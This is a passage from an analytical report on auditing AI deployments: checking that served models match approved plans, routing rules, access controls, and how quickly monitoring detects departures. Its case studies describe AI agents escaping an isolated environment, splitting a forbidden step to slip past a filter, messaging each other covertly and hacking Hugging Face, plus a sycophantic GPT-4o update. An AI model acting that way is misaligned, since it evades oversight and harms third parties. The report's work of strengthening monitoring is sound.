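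A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the provider from switching to other weights without detection. For each answer, the provider then proves that the output came from running the committed weights on the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor can check it without learning anything about the weights. The auditor still has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, and someone has to confirm that the committed weights are the approved ones.

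The drawback of cryptographic proofs is the extra computation they require. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, which took 986 seconds to make the commitment for a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. They also repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving.

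That estimate is probably too pessimistic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove facts about how a developer trained a model, in which the developer computes the commitment to the weights once and reuses it in later audits. If zkLLM's commitment can be reused in the same way, the estimate falls from 23 days to 16 minutes. A provider might also be able to prove one pass over the finished answer instead of a separate pass for each token. Even then, the provider would spend many minutes proving an answer that took seconds to write, and today's frontier models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Proofs like these could be practical for a few disputed answers, but not for everyday traffic.

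Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds by checking much less. A neural network computes its output in layers, each using the values from the one before. The provider commits to all these values. The auditor then picks a random value in the last layer and recomputes it from the approved weights and the values that feed into it. The auditor picks one of those values and does the same, continuing back to the input. If the provider used a very different model, a recomputed value somewhere along the path should not match the committed one.

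In experiments on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the check never missed a model that behaved very differently. However, its guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because a slightly altered model may pass. The basic version also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer of a closed model would probably not accept without further protection.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

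An auditor who reruns a request on the approved weights will often get a different answer from the one served, even when the approved model produced both. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with random token selection switched off and got 80 different answers.

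One solution is to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a fixed order and shows them to the user only once they match. *EigenAI* (2026) aims for bit-for-bit identical answers, so that an auditor can settle a dispute by comparing two outputs. This check is simple, but the auditor has to match the provider's hardware and software closely.

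Karvonen and colleagues tolerate the variation instead. The provider and auditor agree on a random seed, a number that determines all the random choices made in generating an answer. The auditor runs the logged prompt and answer through the approved weights with the same seed, and measures how close each token was to being the approved model's pick. When the provider had served the approved model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly separated full-precision models from versions quantized to 4 bits.

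This method requires no extra computation from the provider. The auditor can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it. The method is less sensitive when the auditor has to allow for several types of chip, and it then had trouble detecting a small change in one model's randomness setting. The auditor must trust that the logs are complete and that the provider did not choose the seed after seeing the answer. For a closed model, the auditor probably has to work on the developer's premises, since few developers would hand over their weights.

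In a variant, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, and two tokens are enough to detect the same quantization. This variant proves less, because a match shows that the approved model processed the text but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text, run it through the approved model afterward and submit the resulting record.

Recomputation has a large advantage over an outside test when only some requests go to another model, because a single logged answer can be nearly conclusive. If a share *q* of the requests went to a substitute, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table compares this with an outside test, assuming 50 requests are enough to detect a full substitution. With 50 requests, Miao and colleagues were right at least 91% of the time for each of the four models.

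| Share of requests sent to a substitute | Requests for an outside test | Logged answers to recompute for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 14 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 299 |

The last column assumes that the answers are long enough to judge and that the auditor draws them at random from real users' traffic. The auditor then sends no test prompts for a provider to recognize.

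### When the approved configuration includes two models

Everything so far assumes that the plan names one model. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex used two, with classifiers sending some high-risk cyber requests to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, the weaker model was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI expected the routing to affect a very small portion of traffic. Users who lost access to the stronger model could regain it by joining the trusted access program. The approved configuration therefore included both models, and which one answered depended on the request and the account.

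An outside test with harmless prompts would detect only GPT-5.3-Codex and would not reveal the routing. Miao and colleagues can estimate how often a provider uses a declared fallback model, but they assume that every request is equally likely to be sent to it. That assumption fails here because OpenAI deliberately made some requests more likely than others to be rerouted.

If the classifier failed and hackers got answers from the stronger model, every answer would come from GPT-5.3-Codex, the model named in the release. A check of the model's identity alone would pass this release and might fail one in which the safeguard worked. The auditor needs to verify the routing rule by confirming that each kind of request reached the model the plan assigned to it.

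Choosing the right prompts helps more than sending many. If a tester sends requests that the classifier should catch, nearly all of them ought to reach GPT-5.2, so a small sample can reveal a failure. The tester needs an arrangement with OpenAI, because ordinary accounts that send such requests may lose access or come under stricter checks. At the time, OpenAI applied some checks to whole accounts, so the first few test prompts could change how it handled the rest. It planned to move mostly to checking individual requests.

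OpenAI also said that rerouted customers could see in their API logs the name of the model that had answered. This makes accidental errors easier to notice, but the name is still the provider's claim. A customer could test it by comparing answers labeled GPT-5.2 with answers from GPT-5.2 itself.

An auditor with inside access could do better by drawing a random sample of logged requests, running the approved classifier on each, and checking that the right model answered. This requires a plan that identifies both checkpoints, the classifier and its threshold, and the accounts exempt from routing, as well as what happens if the classifier crashes or GPT-5.2 is unavailable. If the plan specifies only that "high-risk traffic" goes to a weaker model, an auditor can identify every component and still not know whether OpenAI routed the requests correctly.

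### Access and gates

Even a perfect check of the model's identity doesn't show who is using it. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview without permission were presumably using genuine weights, so a hash or attestation would have matched. To find out whether only the approved customers have access, an auditor needs the account list, the usage logs and evidence of who uses each account. Checking the weights also won't detect an approved customer sharing a password or passing the model's answers on to others.

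Identity checks also can't establish that a release passed its gates. A checkpoint's hash is the same whether the safety tests finished before launch, finished after it or never took place. A dated, signed hash can prove that the checkpoint existed by a certain day, but an auditor needs the signed approval record as evidence that the approver had seen the test results before launch.

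## Whether monitoring after approval can detect a departure

A release that matches its plan on launch day can depart from it a week later. Engineers change settings, customers share access, and models do things that nobody tested for. Post-approval monitoring means observing a release after approval to notice departures from the plan or unexpected harm. Staged releases rely on it, because opening a model to a few customers first helps only if the developer notices problems before opening it to everyone. The key measure is therefore the detection lag, the time between the start of a departure and its discovery.

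### What a monitor has to find

The easiest departure to detect is a breach of a clause in the approved plan, such as switching off a required classifier. A program can compare the current setting with the approved one, as a deployment gate does, without interpreting anything users or the model write.

An unforeseen harm is harder to find because it can happen even when the developer follows the plan exactly. The plan has no approved value to compare the behavior with, so someone has to recognize that the behavior is harmful. The discovery is evidence about whether the plan was adequate. It helps show whether the developer followed the plan only if the plan states what the developer must do next, such as pause the release within a day.

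A monitor may also have to find misuse by permitted users. If an employee of a vetted security firm uses the model to attack a hospital, the weights, classifiers and account list can all still match the plan. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so the monitor has to pick out a few dangerous sessions from many similar ones.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It was written for CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Misuse belongs under security, and a missing classifier probably belongs under operations or compliance. Operations and compliance are the closest to checking conformance to an approved plan, and they received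 less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers.

Many of the obstacles Rao and colleagues list are practical. Companies spread their logs across many systems, they lack labeled examples to check a monitor against, and human reviewers can't keep up when a product gains users quickly. Participants also said it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

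### How long a stage has to last

Suppose that a harmful event happens in a fraction *f* of sessions and that the monitor recognizes a fraction *s* of these events, which is its sensitivity. Each session then leads to a detection with probability *fs*. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* sessions is:

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

Take one event per 100,000 sessions and a first stage with 50,000 sessions a day. The chance of detecting at least one event depends on the length of the stage and the quality of the monitor:

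| Length of stage | Monitor recognizes every event | Half of events | A tenth of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 days | 78% | 53% | 14% |
| 6 days | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 12 days | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

A developer that cuts this stage from six days to one loses most of its chance of noticing the problem, even with a perfect monitor. A 95% chance of noticing it requires about 3/(*fs*) sessions. Because the chance depends on the number of sessions rather than days, a two-week preview for a handful of customers may provide less evidence than one busy afternoon of public use.

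If one day of a stage passes without a detection, the same rule lets a developer with a perfect monitor be 95% confident only that harmful events occur in fewer than about 1 in 17,000 sessions. If the public launch brings ten million sessions a day, there could still be up to about 600 harmful events daily.

Real stages are usually less informative than the formula suggests. Harmful sessions tend to come in bursts, since one attacker may run ten in a row. If the events in the example always came in tens, most six-day stages would contain no attacker, and a perfect monitor's chance of detecting any harmful session would fall from 95% to about 26%. The first customers are also often the most carefully vetted, so the stage with the closest supervision may have the lowest rate of misuse. A monitor also misses events in traffic it doesn't cover, so if a fifth of harmful events happen on an unmonitored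 interface, its overall sensitivity cannot exceed 80%.

Broken clauses are much easier to detect by this arithmetic, because a missing classifier affects every session. Even a monitor that detects only one in a hundred affected sessions has a 95% chance of flagging at least one within 300 sessions, or about nine minutes at this traffic. But if *s* is zero, more traffic doesn't help. This was the case on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers' logging was also off.

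### False alarms

A monitor also flags some harmless sessions, and when harm is rare, these easily outnumber the harmful ones it flags. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. At the same event rate, a million sessions contain ten harmful ones. The monitor flags nine of them and about 1,000 harmless sessions, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are correct.

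At 50,000 sessions a day, that is about 50 alerts a day. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the developer needs 25 hours of staff time a day to find about one real event every two days. If it can investigate only ten alerts a day, chosen at random, its effective sensitivity falls from 90% to 18%, and the chance of finding at least one real event in a six-day stage falls from 93% to 42%.

A second automatic check can filter out false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 18 alerts remain from the million sessions, and eight of them are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two similar models given the same text will probably make the same ones.

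The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and a strict search can do much better. Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats marked about one in 110,000 as high risk, and many of those did contain attempts to get dangerous answers. However, a low number of alerts could also mean the search missed a lot.

No developer seems to have published both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of a monitor on live traffic. OpenAI's figure for its Safety Reasoner came from a deliberately hard test set, so it is weak evidence of performance in ordinary use. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but did not say how often. An approver who doesn't know these rates can't calculate how long a stage should last or how many reviewers it needs.

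### Who noticed, and how late

The public record contains a few cases with usable dates:

| Case | What went wrong | Who first brought it to light | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unforeseen harm | Users | 3 days from launch to the start of the rollback |
| Misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | Fault in the served configuration | Users | 30 days from the first misrouted requests to the fix |
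| Forgetful Claude Code, March 2026 | Fault in the served configuration | Users | 15 days from the change to the fix |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorized access | Journalists | 14 days from first access to the news report |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Unforeseen harm in internal use | OpenAI | Not published |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Escape from a test environment | Hugging Face | 9 days from the break-in to OpenAI linking it to its models |

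These cases probably make monitoring look worse than it is. If a monitor finds a wrong setting within five minutes, an engineer fixes it and nobody writes about it. The public mostly hears about failures that outsiders found, such as the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

The Mythos case was a departure from an access rule. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organizations, for defensive security work. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group got in through a contractor's environment, apparently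 with help from someone who worked there. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended further.

The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, so a monitor that looks for attacks would have had little to flag. The requests may also have looked like a contractor's normal traffic. A monitor that checked whether each account's use matched its approved purpose might have done better, since people given a security model normally use it for security.

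That check would also raise false alarms. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, a security executive, estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He thought that with so many people a leak "was bound to happen". Some of those people must have tried the model on something harmless.

The public accounts don't establish whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. They may describe the same incident as Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the accounts do describe that incident, almost all of the two weeks passed before Anthropic found the problem.

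The GPT-4o update was a different kind of failure, because nothing suggests that OpenAI departed from its plan. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the version released on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that this followed widespread complaints. The withdrawal began fairly quickly, probably because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the problem.

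OpenAI had tested this version on users before the full launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. These tests measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so a longer test would only have made OpenAI more confident. The formula above assumes that the monitor measures the right thing, and adding sessions doesn't help if it measures the wrong one.

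### Faults that tests did not catch

The faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 are closer to execution drift, since nobody chose them and they changed what users received. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces them to three bugs. The longest-lasting bug sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs, and users got worse answers. From 5 August, this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much more common, and on 31 August it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, and it deployed the fix on 4 September.

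This delay was due to the monitoring's low sensitivity rather than the fault's rarity. At a rate of 0.8%, a perfect monitor has a 95% chance of encountering an affected request within about 370 requests. Anthropic's quality tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The complaints also seemed contradictory. Some people had constant trouble while others had none, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

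Anthropic was trying to detect the routing fault by judging the quality of Claude's answers, which is hard. Checking whether each request had gone to the right type of server requires no judgment and would probably have found the fault sooner. That check would not have found the other two bugs, which corrupted the way Claude chose its words.

Outsiders also had trouble telling when the faults ended. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, reported no ongoing issues. The routing fix did not reach every platform until 18 September, although by then very few requests were still going to the wrong servers.

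Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The following spring, users again noticed problems before its tests did, this time in Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long the model thinks by default, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
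- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model worse at coding, and removed it four days later.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Staff couldn't reproduce it at first, partly because of unrelated experiments on their own systems. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have. When employees use a different version, as many did here, their experience is poor evidence about what customers are getting.

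The instruction to write shorter answers also passed weeks of internal testing. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one test. Small drops like this are hard to detect. If a model solves 70% of tasks and the drop is three percentage points, a developer needs to run about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, though fewer if both versions get the same tasks.

The deliberate change and the bug both felt like a worse product to users. InfoQ (2026) reports that one commenter suspected Anthropic of deleting the old reasoning to save money. Like the outside tests of a model's identity, user complaints can show that something has changed, but not whether anyone approved the change.

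### A pause that worked

The best case for monitoring comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited number of staff access to the model, monitored its behavior, and saw failures that its tests had not anticipated. In one case, the model was supposed to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted them publicly. In another, it got past a filter by splitting a forbidden step into parts that looked harmless separately.

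OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user. It then restored limited access. The staged release worked as intended, since OpenAI noticed the failures while only a small group was using the model, and the wider group never encountered them.

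OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but by then other people had seen the method and used it in their own work. That did little harm in this case, but if a model publishes something dangerous, even a short delay in detecting it may be too long.

The evidence for the new monitor is also limited. OpenAI repeated a few of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It gave no rates, and the repeated sessions did not always go the same way as the originals. Zvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* credits OpenAI for the pause but warns that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". Testing a monitor on known failures does not show how well it would detect new kinds.

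### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its account of the pause on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its models had probably attacked Hugging Face. That attack came from internal tests and not from a release, but it has produced an unusually detailed record of what one developer's monitoring noticed and what staff then did. OpenAI's incident report gives the main dates:

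- **26 May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July.
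- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it, without knowing who.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the attack to its own models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to both notice and act on warning signs. The dates suggest that acting was the bigger problem. OpenAI's tools and staff had detected something wrong three times before the attack, first more than six weeks earlier. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May.

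An estimate of the chance of detection has to account for how staff respond to alerts. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful events but staff stop the activity after only one real alert in ten, the developer stops 9% of those events. False alarms also make staff more likely to dismiss the next alert, just as routine overrides weaken a deployment gate.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable at the time. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including almost none of the reasoning of the models or the employees in their own words. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes all three earlier warnings.

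### Whether production safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards during these tests to measure the models' full abilities. In September, OpenAI wrote that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time "would have prevented" the incident. If so, the incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's testing than about its releases.

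OpenAI described the evidence more cautiously in its August report. It said its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in the hacking test as unsafe. It also reported two results that it called preliminary. The models' tendency to attack off-limits systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product. "Auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session that OpenAI tested.

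A good argument supports OpenAI's conclusion. Breaking into a company takes many steps, and a safeguard needs to block only one essential step to stop the attack. If an attack had ten essential steps and auto-review had an independent 80% chance of blocking each, the attack would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

However, the steps are not independent. A model that finds one blind spot can use it again, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split up a forbidden step. The agents in July also shared what they learned with one another. OpenAI tested its safeguards on records of sessions that had run without them, but a model that is blocked may try something else.

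A hundredfold reduction can also be too small when there are many attempts. Suppose half of all sessions would lead to an attack on off-limits systems without the safeguards, and 0.5% still do with them. In 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one attack is over 99%. If auto-review stops nine in ten of the remaining attacks, the chance is still 39%. These numbers are invented, and many such attacks would fail or do little damage, but the example shows why a safeguard that is adequate for one customer may not be for a large fleet of agents.

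OpenAI also tested the safeguards on sessions it already knew were dangerous. It did not report how many harmless sessions they would have flagged, and a system that flags every session would also have flagged this attack. A flag may not stop an attack, since auto-review sometimes only asks the user to confirm an action. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers but does not require them to use it.

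The safeguards would probably have made the attack much less likely, but OpenAI's tests don't support the claim that they would have prevented it. OpenAI could provide better evidence by fixing the safeguards' settings in advance, giving outside evaluators a mixture of dangerous and ordinary sessions without labels, and publishing how often the safeguards miss dangerous sessions and how often they flag ordinary ones. The evaluators would also need to run the models live against the safeguards, in a properly isolated environment, to see whether the models find a way around them.

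OpenAI also claims that the monitor it uses now, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, this kind of monitoring focused on employees' coding work, not research tests. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is sensible, but it will last only if false alarms are rare enough for people to tolerate the pauses.

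### Which departures monitoring catches

Monitoring can reliably catch a wrong setting by making the same kind of automatic comparison as a deployment gate. For safeguards, the developer can add a check that doesn't depend on any log. Every hour, a program sends a few obviously forbidden requests through each product and raises an alarm if the classifier blocks none of them. A missing classifier then goes unnoticed for an hour at most. Like the gate, this check covers only the products that someone has thought to list.

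User complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of check because they are much better at revealing a decline in quality than a missing safeguard. People complain about a forgetful coding assistant or a chatbot that flatters them, and if enough do, the developer finds out within days or weeks. But someone who receives an answer that a classifier should have blocked is usually happy to have it, and so is unlikely to report it.

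Rare misuse by permitted users will often go unnoticed in a short stage, and so will unauthorized people who use a model for harmless things. A developer can measure how much its monitoring misses. Its staff could run 60 realistic attacks from ordinary accounts without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers stop 54 of them, the sensitivity of the whole process, including the reviewers, is about 90%, and plausibly between 80% and 95%. This would give an approver a measured estimate, though only for the kinds of attack that the staff think of.

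Some departures, such as a skipped test or an approval that nobody gave, leave no trace in a model's traffic. Monitoring can't detect them, so an examiner still needs the approval record.

A plan that relies on monitoring should set a minimum number of sessions for each stage, not just a number of days, and should name the person who has to pause the release after a serious alert. If a stage needs 300,000 sessions and has had only 50,000 by the date planned for the next stage, the developer can extend the current stage or ask the approver to accept weaker evidence. If the developer starts the next stage without doing either, it has missed a gate.
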